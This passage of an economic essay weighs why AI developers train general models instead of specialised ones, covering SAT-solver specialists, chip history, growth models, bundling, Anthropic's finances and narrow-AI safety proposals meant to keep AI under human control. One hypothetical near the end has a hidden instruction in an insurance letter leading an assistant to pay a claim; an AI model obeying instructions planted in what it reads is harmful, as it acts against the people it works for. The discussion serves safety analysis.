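The specialists beat the best general solver in 121 of the 189 families, but some failures were large. In one family, the specialist was 917 times faster than the general solver before proof checking was included and more than three times slower afterwards, because its proofs took so long to verify. In another, the test set included a single formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. The specialist had been developed without any formula like it, and scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver.

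Building a specialist saves time overall only if the user has enough formulas to solve. If it takes an hour and a half to build and solves each formula in one second instead of five, it breaks even after 1,350 formulas. Green and colleagues simulated different numbers of formulas and processors to compare building a specialist with running the existing solvers, alone or in parallel. Above 2,000 formulas, building a specialist was the best policy for most families of formulas on every size of machine.

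The results were weaker in real software. The researchers built specialists for five existing systems and tried them on new problems. The specialists beat the original tools in only two systems, both of which check whether circuit designs are equivalent. Some of the other systems skip proof checking, reuse work from one formula to the next, or have replaced SAT with a faster method of their own.

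Green and colleagues say a task must meet three conditions for this approach to work: its inputs must come in varied types, its performance must be measurable, and a computer must be able to check the results efficiently. SAT meets all three unusually well. Many office tasks don't meet the third, because checking whether a contract summary is fair takes nearly as much skill as writing it. Testing a specialist for such tasks would remain expensive even if creating the specialist cost almost nothing.

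Where the conditions do hold, general models reduce s, the cost of building a specialist. If coding agents cut s in the worked example from 50 to 5, a specialist built from scratch pays for itself after about 444 million uses instead of 5.4 billion. This lower s depends on somebody having already trained a general model, and without one it is still 50. The rise in the break-even point F / (s − a) from about 20 tasks to 250 therefore does not count against general models. If companies used the general model only to write specialised systems, 100 tasks would cost 1,500 (1,000 to train the model and 500 to build the systems), compared with 5,000 without it, and the model would repay its training cost at the twenty-third task.

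The developer may have trouble collecting that money. A SAT specialist cost $37 on average, about $34 of which was for the coding agent. After that, the user can run the solver as often as they like without paying the model's developer.

### The example of computer chips

Computer chips went through a similar change. Early computers were built for specific jobs such as calculating the paths of shells. General-purpose processors then took over, because each new group of users brought in money for research, and the resulting improvements attracted more users. Some early supercomputers used specialised hardware, but it became hard to justify because ordinary chips caught up so quickly.

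Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that this process has reversed. A specialised chip gives its user a single large gain in performance, which lasts until general chips catch up. The performance per dollar of general chips rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by less than 10% a year after 2008. General chips would take about six years to match a tenfold advantage at the earlier rate, and 24 years at 10% a year.

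A specialised chip is therefore worth building when enough people need the same calculation and general-purpose chips are improving slowly. Thompson and Spanuth add that as users switch to specialised chips, general-purpose chips bring in less money for research and improve more slowly, which gives the remaining users more reason to switch. Users whose work is too varied, or whose market is too small for a chip of their own, are left with hardware that hardly improves.

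Many AI tasks now have the high volume that specialised models need, but general models are still improving. A company that builds a specialised model for difficult work in text or code still risks seeing it overtaken by a general one, much as general-purpose processors overtook early supercomputers. This happened to OpenAI's contest programming system.

Further gains in capability matter much less for an easy task, such as sorting referrals, that a model already does correctly. The relevant rate of progress is then how fast the cost of using a good enough model falls, and that could slow. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. He assumes that the efficiency of memory use per token improves by 30% a year, but says this rate could fall to 15% because one of the main compression methods is near its theoretical limit. If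 costs fell more slowly, small models would become more attractive for high-volume work, even as the largest models became more capable.

Cheap specialists also depend less on a slowdown than custom chips do, because a chip that takes years to design needs a lasting advantage. A company that spends $37 on a SAT solver can recover the money within weeks or days and order another when a better coding agent appears.

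### Many products from one source

Buyers may end up mostly using specialised systems, while developers continue to train general models to produce them. The chip industry shows how specialised and general systems can support each other. Google designed its Tensor Processing Units only for deep learning calculations, and such chips now train and run AI models that serve thousands of tasks. Similarly, a general model can be too expensive to use for every routine query but still worth training, because developers can use it to train other models, fine-tune it for specific tasks or have it write programs.

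Specialised models made by fine-tuning a general model, or by training on its answers, can share flaws that buyers do not see. If a base model has learned a false medical claim, fine-tuning it on referral letters may leave the claim in place, because none of the new examples contradict it. A model trained to copy another model's answers also learns its mistakes. And anyone who finds an input that causes errors in an open-weight model can try it on every product derived from that model.

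Shared errors matter most when one system is supposed to check another. Suppose a hospital uses two AI products to read referral letters, and each misreads 2% of them. If their errors are independent, both misread one letter in 2,500. If both products come from one base model and fail on the same letters, both misread one in 50. The hospital cannot tell from the products' different brand names and specialities whether their errors are independent.

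Specialists written as ordinary code do not contain a base model's weights, but they can still depend on shared parts. When Green and colleagues ran their solvers on families they had not been built for, the checking software rejected answers in seven combinations of solver and family. In one, the solver had made a real error, because it sometimes lost minus signs when reading very long lines. In the other six, the answers were correct, and a single bug in one of the checking tools had caused the rejections.

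## Whether lower cost or a larger market drives developers toward generality

Training one model for many tasks can save a developer money, but developers may have other reasons to build general models. A model that can do more kinds of work has more potential buyers, and some developers set out to build general intelligence before they had much to sell. People who expect general AI also often cite economic growth.

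### The growth argument

The growth argument starts from the idea that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A restaurant with a machine that cooks any dish instantly still needs waiters to carry the plates, so the number of waiters limits how many meals it can serve. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links".

In a simple version, an economy's output Y is the harmonic mean of n equally weighted tasks, where y₁ is the quantity of the first task, y₂ the quantity of the second, and so on:

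Y = n / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/yₙ)

With ten tasks, each in quantity 1, the sum in brackets is 10 and output is 10/10 = 1. If a machine can then do one task in unlimited quantity, that task's term falls to zero and the other nine stay the same.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 | unlimited |

Perfecting half the tasks doubles output, and perfecting 90% of them multiplies it by ten. Perfecting the first of ten tasks adds only 11%, while perfecting the ninth doubles output from five to ten times its original level, so the largest gains come when people have almost no tasks left.

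Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more general formula. If machines perfect the tasks that make up a share q of total cost, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − q))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The harmonic mean is the case where σ = 1/2. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value, which makes the gains much smaller. Perfecting half the tasks raises output by about 35%, and perfecting 90% multiplies it by about 2.7. Software accounts for roughly 2% of American output, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of the economy, so output would rise by less than a fifth even if machines did all of that work without limit. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no weak links, and perfecting a single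 task would make output unlimited.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the next few decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with constant growth. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

An earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones has the same structure: bottlenecks can restrain growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects faster growth only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, dampens growth by treating human and machine tasks as complements. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a model by Restrepo has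 a slightly weaker condition, in which machines have to take over every task that growth depends on but people can keep supplementary work.

The growth argument is a reason to want nearly all work automated, whether by one general model or many specialised ones. Ten systems that each perfected one task would produce the same output as one system that perfected all ten.

### Who pays for growth

A developer earns what its customers pay, not the aggregate growth its models produce, and that payment can be much less than the value customers receive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion a year of value beyond what they paid for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined worldwide revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026.

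Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that most of the economic benefit of research goes to people outside the company that paid for it. This weakens a company's incentive to use AI for research, even if the research would add a lot to economic growth.

A single job shows how growth and revenue can diverge. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report, one hour for each of ten steps. If software does five of the steps instantly, she can write twice as many reports. If it does nine, she can write ten times as many as she could without it, as in the table. But each automated step saves the employer only one hour's pay per report, so an employer that needs a fixed number of reports has no reason to pay more for the ninth step than for the first.

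Automating the ninth step is worth more to an employer that has unlimited orders and cannot find enough analysts. Automating the tenth can also save the cost of recruiting, training and supervising people for the job. Companies can therefore have some of the incentive for complete automation that the growth models describe, but only to the extent that buyers will pay for it.

### The market for labour

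Investors may respond to growth potential because they see it as the size of a market. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made this case in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, when they founded the company, which sells training environments. They measured the potential market by what employers pay workers, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

Epoch AI's article on broad automation similarly argues that AI would create the most economic value by automating labour, because the economy now spends more on labour than on anything else. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research and development labour. The article therefore expects AI laboratories to earn more from systems that can browse the internet, operate commercial software and do ordinary office work than from models with the reasoning skills of a Nobel laureate.

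Korinek and Vipra consider the extreme case, in which a model could do any cognitive task, and any physical task when connected to suitable machines. They write that the market for such models "would be the entire economy". They call this speculative, but they think the hope of large future rewards explains why so many companies had entered a market worth only about $3 billion in 2023.

Such a market could justify spending that present uses do not. Suppose a developer's current model serves 100 tasks and earns $2 billion after running costs. A successor would cost $10 billion to train and earn no more from those tasks, but it would have a 10% chance of winning business worth 1% of American wages for one year. That chance is worth $18 billion on average, before running costs, so the successor could be worth training.

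Total wages greatly overstate what developers could earn. An employer will not normally pay more for a system than it saves, and competition can push the price well below that. If AI did half of all American work at a tenth of the present wage, developers would receive $0.9 trillion a year, compared with total wages of $18 trillion. DSHR's Blog (2026) criticises a forecast that put the AI market at $28.5 trillion. Business applications made up $22.7 trillion of that, or about 70% of annual American output. The blog attributes much of the earlier demand for AI to subsidised prices and reports that business customers became less enthusiastic as the subsidies shrank.

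Market size also gives a company no reason to prefer one model to many, since it could pursue the same wages with a thousand specialised systems. In the worked example, those systems would cost 50,000, compared with 2,000 for one general model adapted to all thousand tasks. Market size helps to explain how many tasks a developer wants to cover and how much it will spend, while the cost structure explains why it would cover them with one model.

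### One subscription and one integration

Buyers have their own reasons to prefer a general product. A company that uses one product for ten tasks has one contract to negotiate, one interface for its staff to learn and one system to connect to its records.

In the earlier worked example, each of the 100 tasks had 100 customers, and each customer spent 0.5 on installation, for a total of 5,000. If instead there were 1,000 customers who each needed ten of the tasks, and one installation covered all ten, installation would cost 500. The saving of 4,500 would be larger than the 3,900 saved by sharing the training. Real savings would be smaller, because a hospital has to connect its appointment records and its X-ray archive separately even if one product uses both.

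Selling several services together can also increase a developer's revenue. Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson showed in 1999 that a seller of information goods, which cost almost nothing to copy, can often earn more by bundling many of them than by selling each one separately.

Suppose a lawyer would pay $30 a month for help with contracts and $10 for help with code, while a programmer would pay $10 for contracts and $30 for code. If the developer sells the two services separately, it does best by charging $30 for each. The lawyer buys only the contract service, the programmer buys only the code service, and revenue is $60. If the developer sells the services as a $40 bundle, both people buy it and revenue rises to $80. The bundle earns more because both buyers value the pair at $40, even though they value each service differently. With many services, a buyer's high and low valuations tend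 to cancel out, so a single price can suit most buyers.

The gain from bundling disappears if the same person values both services highly. If the lawyer would pay $30 for each service and the programmer $10 for each, the developer can earn at most $60, with or without a bundle.

Whether bundling is more profitable also depends on running costs. If providing one service to one buyer costs c dollars a month, the bundle in the original example earns 80 − 4c and separate sales earn 60 − 2c, so the bundle earns more only if c is less than $10. Above that, answering the lawyer's coding questions costs the developer more than the lawyer would pay for the answers. The case for bundling is therefore weaker for AI than for music or software that runs on the buyer's own computer, although a lawyer who rarely asks about code would cost the developer little.

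Bundling appears to explain only part of the business. Anthropic sells monthly subscriptions, but most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use of its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. These customers do not pay a fixed price for a bundle, though they may still save by connecting their systems to only one supplier.

Bundling and shared integration are also stronger reasons to build a general product than a general model. A developer could put ten specialised models behind one interface, sell them with one subscription and keep most of these advantages.

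### What developers say they are trying to do

OpenAI has said since its founding in 2015 that its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". For years, it had very little revenue. You and Bye report that it took in $28 million in 2022, which included ChatGPT's first month. Sales to existing customers could not have justified its research at that point, so the reason for it must have been either the mission or the hope of a future market.

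Korinek and Vipra describe how OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for the growing amount of computing power its mission required. Microsoft first invested $1 billion and could reportedly receive up to 100 times that amount before further profits went to OpenAI's non-profit parent. A limit that high makes sense only if the investor thinks the eventual market could be enormous.

Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance profit against the benefit of humanity. According to Daily Sabah, its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on important matters. They could therefore pursue goals that other shareholders would reject. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. This suggests that revenue is not its only consideration,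 but the decision was about when to train a model rather than how general to make it.

Mechanize wants "the full automation of the economy". Its essay *The future of AI is already written* argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely determined which technologies people will develop, and in what order. If so, developers' missions make little difference, because somebody else would build the same systems. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

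A company's statements of purpose are limited evidence of its motives, and what it spends money on is more informative. A company that promises to build general intelligence may believe in the goal, but the promise can also help it recruit researchers and raise money.

### What each motive would lead a developer to do

A developer that cared only about cost would add a task whenever the revenue exceeded the cost of adapting and running the model. In the worked example, adapting the model to a task costs 1, so the developer would stop at 100 tasks if each earned more than 1 after running costs and the next would earn 0.8.

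A developer that wanted a share of the whole market for labour would spend far more than it could earn back from the tasks its models do now, hoping that a later model could do work no current model can.

A developer whose goal was general intelligence itself would keep broadening its models even when neither current revenue nor the expected market justified the expense.

All three would build models that serve many tasks, so breadth alone cannot distinguish them. Anthropic's product line, for example, fits any of them. Its Claude models come in four tiers (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) and power a chatbot, a coding agent and an agent for office work. Using the same family of models for different types of work is what one would expect if sharing training saves money, but it does not show why the company wanted to serve those markets.

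### The weight of coding

Anthropic's recent revenue depends heavily on coding. Daily Sabah credits the company's early focus on coding with bringing it to the front of the industry and attracting business customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the company's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

You and Bye estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The total is approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. One explanation they consider is that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. They compare this with the release of ChatGPT, which brought a burst of growth that later slowed.

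If revenue from coding covers most of the shared training cost F, the developer depends less on other tasks to recover F than the break-even formula implies. It still has good reason to serve those tasks, but it could have afforded the model without them.

Even a company with so much coding revenue has reasons not to train a model only for code. Programmers give instructions in ordinary language and ask for software that handles invoices or medical records, so a coding model needs a good deal of general knowledge. The company may also expect other kinds of work to become equally profitable.

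Emphasizing coding also fits a mission to build general intelligence, because better coding models can speed up AI research. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. A developer with no interest in selling coding tools might still have chosen to improve coding first.

### Spending ahead of revenue

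Anthropic's spending has exceeded its sales. Daily Sabah reports the company's revenue and operating loss, which add up to its operating costs.

| Period | Revenue ($ billions) | Operating loss ($ billions) | Operating costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 | $8.72 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 | $2.76 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 0.69 | $1.04 |

The figures for 2025 imply operating costs of about $12.7 billion, more than the $9.7 billion press reports had suggested before the company published its accounts. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

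In 2024, Anthropic's costs were nearly nine times its revenue. A company that added tasks only when they would pay for themselves would probably not have spent so much, unless it was already confident of very rapid growth. By the first half of 2026, revenue nearly covered costs, and in the second quarter the company made an operating profit of almost $1 billion. This counts against the view that customers would lose interest as AI companies reduced their subsidies. The earlier losses are therefore better evidence than the current accounts of what the company expected from the market.

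Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. About half is due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. To meet these commitments without raising that share, it would need roughly $190 billion in annual revenue, nearly three times its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

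The Indian Express cites a lower tally from the *New York Times*, up to $807 billion, and notes that some agreements are conditional, so Anthropic may end up spending less.

These commitments show that the company expects a much larger market, but not necessarily a broader one. Suppliers require customers to book computing capacity years in advance, even for work the models can already do. Anthropic's existing customers also now spend about nine times what they spent a year earlier. If the same programmers and offices keep increasing their use, Anthropic could pay for the capacity without adding many new kinds of work, which would be an economy of scale rather than scope.

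Investors appear to be paying for growth well beyond the present business. Hindustan Times cites reports that Anthropic could be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion when it goes public, about 22 to 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The company's prospectus encourages such expectations by citing an estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by the end of 2031, which it suggests is probably too low. However, most of that impact could go to people who use AI rather than become revenue for those who sell it.

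The largest technology companies were on track to spend about $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026). You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI industry's revenue was running at about $175 billion a year in June. Data centres last for several years, so one year's spending is not directly comparable with one year's revenue, but a gap this large makes commercial sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

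Cost savings do less to explain why smaller developers build general models. You and Bye report that every developer specialising in AI, other than OpenAI and Anthropic, was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total. Companies with so little revenue are unlikely to recover the cost of a leading general model from present uses, so those still training such models are probably relying on a future market, a mission or support from a larger business.

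### Niche uses

Niche tasks are a better test of motive than popular ones, because commercial developers have little reason to spend money on them. A developer guided by cost would skip an unprofitable niche task, and one that wanted as much of the labour market as possible would give it lower priority than larger occupations. But a developer that defines general intelligence as the ability to do any cognitive task would eventually have to include it.

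So far, developers' priorities look mostly commercial. Anthropic's growth has come from software and office work, and suppliers of training exercises have also seen demand move towards office tasks. According to Hindustan Times, about 250 organisations each spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, so the company has a strong reason to improve what those customers use most.

A niche user may still be able to use the general model. Someone who catalogues medieval seals can write instructions for Claude and pay for each use, even if Anthropic has never trained it for that work. Users in a neglected niche therefore still have a product, but it performs worse and they must adapt it themselves. This neglect is hard to measure because revenue figures do not include people who tried a model and gave up.

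You and Bye ask whether AI revenue will spread beyond coding or slow down once most programmers have adopted it. A slowdown would help show what motivates developers. Those that cared mainly about cost would stop paying to extend their models into work that earned too little, while those that expected a larger market later, or wanted general intelligence for its own sake, would continue as long as investors funded them.

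## Whether narrow-AI strategies survive the cost pressure

Whatever their motives, developers have reasons to train one broad model instead of many specialised systems. A narrow-AI strategy requires them to hold back, even though a broad model is often cheaper. Three proposals from 2025 involve different kinds of restraint. All three come from people who fear that highly capable AI could escape human control, and none would ban broad knowledge as such.

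### What the proposals forbid and permit

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines full artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to stop anyone from building a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts.

He would permit systems that lack at least one of the three properties, which he calls "Tool AI". His examples, in the *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, include an auction-bidding program (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable) and AlphaGo, which excels at the board game Go but can do nothing else. Systems that combine two of the properties would need more careful management. A model that was both general and very capable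 could therefore be permitted if it only answered questions.

Aguirre thinks companies are racing towards AGI because they hope to capture part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing workers. He does not expect them to stop voluntarily, so he proposes legal limits on computing power and stricter liability. With those in place, he expects companies to invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised, and he thinks start-ups would have more room.

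Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system could help human scientists, support research on safer AI, or act as a guardrail for other systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. Because the proposal is a design and not a ban, other developers could still build agents.

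Bengio and colleagues mention narrow knowledge as a separate way to reduce risk, alongside restricting a system's actions and how far ahead it can plan, but their proposed Scientist AI is meant to understand the world broadly. They warn that competitive pressure makes developers less cautious, and that some operators may release dangerous agents for profit. They accept that many human tasks require agency, so a company that sold only Scientist AI would give up part of the market.

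The most restrictive of the three is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models could use at most 10^23 operations. The coalition would also restrict research into more capable general AI.

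People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would explicitly exempt safe, application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. Some narrow systems would hardly need an exemption. Aguirre puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the treaty's limit, and Keep The Future Human puts AlphaFold's at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's. AlphaFold's training compute is therefore about one-fiftieth of the amount at which monitoring would start.

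Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. In their account, companies that worry about catastrophe but keep racing are stuck in a collective action problem, which only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments could solve.

### The argument against narrow strategies

The cost argument against these proposals has four premises:

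1. Shared training is cheaper for the tasks buyers want.
2. Competing firms adopt the cheaper method.
3. The cheaper method produces the kind of generality the proposals fear.
4. A firm that abstains alone loses its market.

If all four are true, a strategy that depends on companies choosing narrow AI will fail even if narrow systems could do every job.

The claim that shared training is cheaper is well supported for work in text and code. It is weaker for tasks such as predicting protein structures, and for high-volume tasks, where a specialized model's lower running cost matters most. But many of the cheapest specialized models are derived from a general model, so they also rely on shared training.

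Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task. Even if he is right, narrow systems may still cost more than general ones. He also notes that some apparently narrow tasks need broad knowledge. A fairly small system can drive a car reasonably well, but making it reliable enough to be safe requires extensive understanding of the world.

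Competing firms may not always adopt the cheaper method, because buyers also care about quality and a developer may put safety ahead of profit. But most firms don't have to decide whether to train a general model. They choose between adapting one that already exists and building their own system, which costs 50 times as much. A single developer that trains a general model and sells access to it can therefore give every other firm the cheaper option. A voluntary strategy would work only if nearly every company able to train such a model declined to do so.

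### Broad knowledge and bounded tasks

The third premise is the hardest to defend. The proposals mainly concern systems that combine breadth, great capability and freedom to act. Shared training produces the breadth and helps pay for the capability, but it does not require the developer to give the model any freedom to act.

Eric Drexler, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, has considered constraining a very capable system by controlling what it knows. As FHI describes it, this approach separates the ability to learn from knowledge of a particular domain. Each specialist system gets only the knowledge its domain requires, and engineers combine several of them in well-defined ways. The specialists might share the ability to learn, but they would give up much of the broad knowledge that makes pretraining useful for so many tasks.

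Drexler's other approach is to limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. His main example is translation. A system translates better with knowledge of law, history, chemistry and sport. To translate "the bowler took a hat-trick", for example, it needs some knowledge of cricket. This knowledge doesn't expand its task, which ends when it returns the translated sentence. If developers train the system to be both accurate and efficient, the training penalizes any computation it uses for something other than translating.

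Drexler leaves open how many tasks are like this. He expects broad knowledge to help with driving cars or planning a city's transport without being dangerous in itself. But he warns that an autonomous corporation with similar knowledge and no limits on its pursuit of profit could create enormous risks.

The same distinction came up in an online discussion in 2023. One participant asked whether people who said "narrow AI" were confusing AI with narrow goals and AI with only specialised knowledge. The participant who had given the trillion-dollar example replied that his point was about cost. He had read Drexler's earlier work as describing developers who train a new model for each task, and he now thought they would share most of the cost across tasks. Another participant argued that models with broad knowledge and narrow responsibilities would probably be safer, at least in the medium term.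 He preferred one law-abiding model that many organisations could use to having each organisation train its own.

So a company can use the cheapest training method and still sell products with narrow roles. Scientist AI would similarly depend on broad knowledge, since a guardrail has to predict the consequences of actions in medicine, software and many other fields.

A non-agentic general model might still be expensive. Its training objective differs from that of today's agents, so somebody might have to pay the fixed cost F a second time. Suppose F is again 1,000, and only 30 of the 100 tasks can be done without agency. At an additional cost of 1 per task, the total is 1,030, or about 34 per task. This is less than the 50 per task that a specialised system costs, but about three times the 11 per task of a general model that can do all 100 tasks.

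### Unused abilities

The main reply to Drexler is that a narrow role is easy to change. A translation product built on a broad model may also be able to write code, plan projects and persuade people, even if nobody has asked it to. Its developer can use those abilities by giving it new instructions and connecting it to other software.

Suppose a new role would earn 5. The owner of a broad model can adapt it for 1 and make a profit. The owner of a translator trained from scratch would have to spend 50 on a second system, and so has no financial reason to add the role. Limits on what a model knows are therefore more expensive to remove than limits on its role. The comparison of F, a and s leaves out this safety advantage.

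Developers may also not know what their product can do. Aguirre notes that GPT-4 was trained to generate text but acquired many capabilities that its trainers did not predict or intend. In Keep The Future Human, he concedes that pushing hard to increase autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. He also concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Drexler, too, acknowledged in 2023 that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought. He expected people to build them even though he saw little advantage in it.

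The risk that a translation model will be given another role depends on who controls it. Customers who can only send text and receive a translation cannot repurpose the model, but the developer can, and so can customers who have the weights. A distilled translator offers more protection because it may have few other abilities left to use. It still benefits from shared training, but the larger model it was distilled from still exists.

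The reply therefore weakens Drexler's case but doesn't fully defend the third premise. Shared training makes a broad autonomous system cheap to develop, but someone still has to want the autonomy, usually to save wages. Suppose a piece of work costs $100 when a person does it alone. With an AI assistant, the employer still pays $40 for a person to direct and check it. An autonomous agent reduces that labor cost to $10 but makes more mistakes. If we ignore the price of the AI itself, the employer gains from autonomy only if the extra mistakes cost less than $30 on average. They may well cost less than that for routine emails but more for cancer diagnoses.

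### Abstaining alone

Whether a firm loses its market by not training a general model depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two firms could serve the 100 tasks in the worked example, and buyers would pay up to 60 per task. If both firms build specialised systems, they each get 50 tasks and make a profit of 10 on each task. If only one trains a general model, it can charge 45, less than a specialised system costs, and win all 100 tasks. If both train general models, they might each get 50 tasks, but competition might bring the price down to 25.

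| Firm's choice | Its profit if the rival builds specialised systems ($ millions, hypothetical) | Its profit if the rival trains a general model ($ millions, hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Builds specialised systems | 500 | 0 |
| Trains a general model | 3,400 | 200 |

Each firm earns more with a general model whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither had one than if both did. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race, saying that it would happen without him. Buyers pay 25 per task when the firms compete, instead of 60, so they would bear much of the cost of an agreement to forgo general models.

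How much a narrow-AI strategy costs a firm depends on what the firm gives up. A firm that only declines to train a general model of its own can still adapt someone else's. A firm that sells protein predictions may lose nothing. A firm that refuses to sell autonomous systems loses customers who can tolerate mistakes, but it may keep the ones for whom mistakes are unacceptable.

One country's restraint would probably not last long either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

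### A translator for insurance letters

A hypothetical translation service for insurers illustrates these pressures when a narrow system would be good enough. Each insurer receives 5 million pages of Spanish letters a year and needs them in English. Bilingual staff have tested a general model and a specialised translator on a sample and found both acceptable.

The developer already owns the general model and expects the service to last four years. It can adapt the model for $1 million and run it for $0.010 a page, distil a translator for $2 million and run it for $0.001 a page, or train a translator from scratch for $50 million and also run it for $0.001 a page.

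| Customers | Pages over four years | General model | Distilled translator | Translator from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 insurer | 20 million | $1.2 million | $2.02 million | $50.02 million |
| 20 insurers | 400 million | $5 million | $2.4 million | $50.4 million |

The developer would use the general model if it had one customer and distil a translator if it had 20. It would not train a translator from scratch in either case, so even the narrow product would depend on a general model.

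If the insurers might also pay for summaries or draft replies, the general model lets the developer add these services with little extra work. The developer has more reason to choose the distilled translator if it expects to sell only translation, or if customers want to run the model on their own computers.

If each option sells at cost, one of the 20 insurers would pay $0.0125 a page for the general model or $0.006 for the distilled translator, so the translator would save it $32,500 a year. But the insurer already has a contract for the general model, and connecting a second product to its mail system would cost $100,000. Recovering that money would take about three years, so the insurer might reasonably stay with the general model.

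The insurer might still choose a small translator for privacy, since the letters contain medical details and the translator could run in its own offices. It might also want to approve one fixed version instead of testing again each time the general model changed. If a letter contained a hidden instruction to approve the claim, an assistant connected to the payment system might pay the claim, whereas a product that can only return a translation would at worst produce a bad one. But the insurer would get most of this security benefit from a general model with no access to payments.

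A year later, the insurer wants a system that sorts the letters and pays simple claims. If it uses the general model, it can write new instructions and connect the payment system, but if it uses the distilled translator, which can't do this work, it has to buy something else. That is a small obstacle if the new system would save $500,000 a year in wages, so choosing a narrow translator doesn't keep the insurer from buying an agent.

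With one customer, the general model is $0.82 million cheaper over four years. If a rule added more than this to the general model's cost, for instance by requiring tests of abilities that translation does not use, the developer would distil a translator instead.

### Voluntary choice, enforcement and limits on autonomy

A strategy that relies on companies choosing to forgo general models is unlikely to survive. Too many companies would have to turn down a cheaper method, and a single company that adopted it could supply the others. Companies may still choose to make many narrow products because, as Keep The Future Human notes, high running costs are already pushing them towards smaller, specialised models. But the spread of these models does not mean that any company has stopped training general ones.

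Enforcement can overcome the cost pressure if a firm expects to lose more by breaking the rules than it gains. In the example with two firms, a firm gains 2,900 by training a general model while its rival abstains, so the penalty has to exceed 2,900. If inspectors catch only half of violations, it has to exceed 5,800. The more money shared training saves, the stronger enforcement has to be.

A limit on computing power would also become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model as capable as GPT-4 would fit under their limit less than three years after GPT-4. This is partly why they want to restrict research. Even with research restricted, the treaty would leave people with fairly general models.

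Developers under such a limit would still have reason to share training across tasks. Keep The Future Human suggests that they might spend half of their computing budget on a general model and half on making it exceptionally good at a few tasks. The limit would also help specialised systems, because a new general model would be less likely to overtake them as quickly as o3 overtook OpenAI's contest system.

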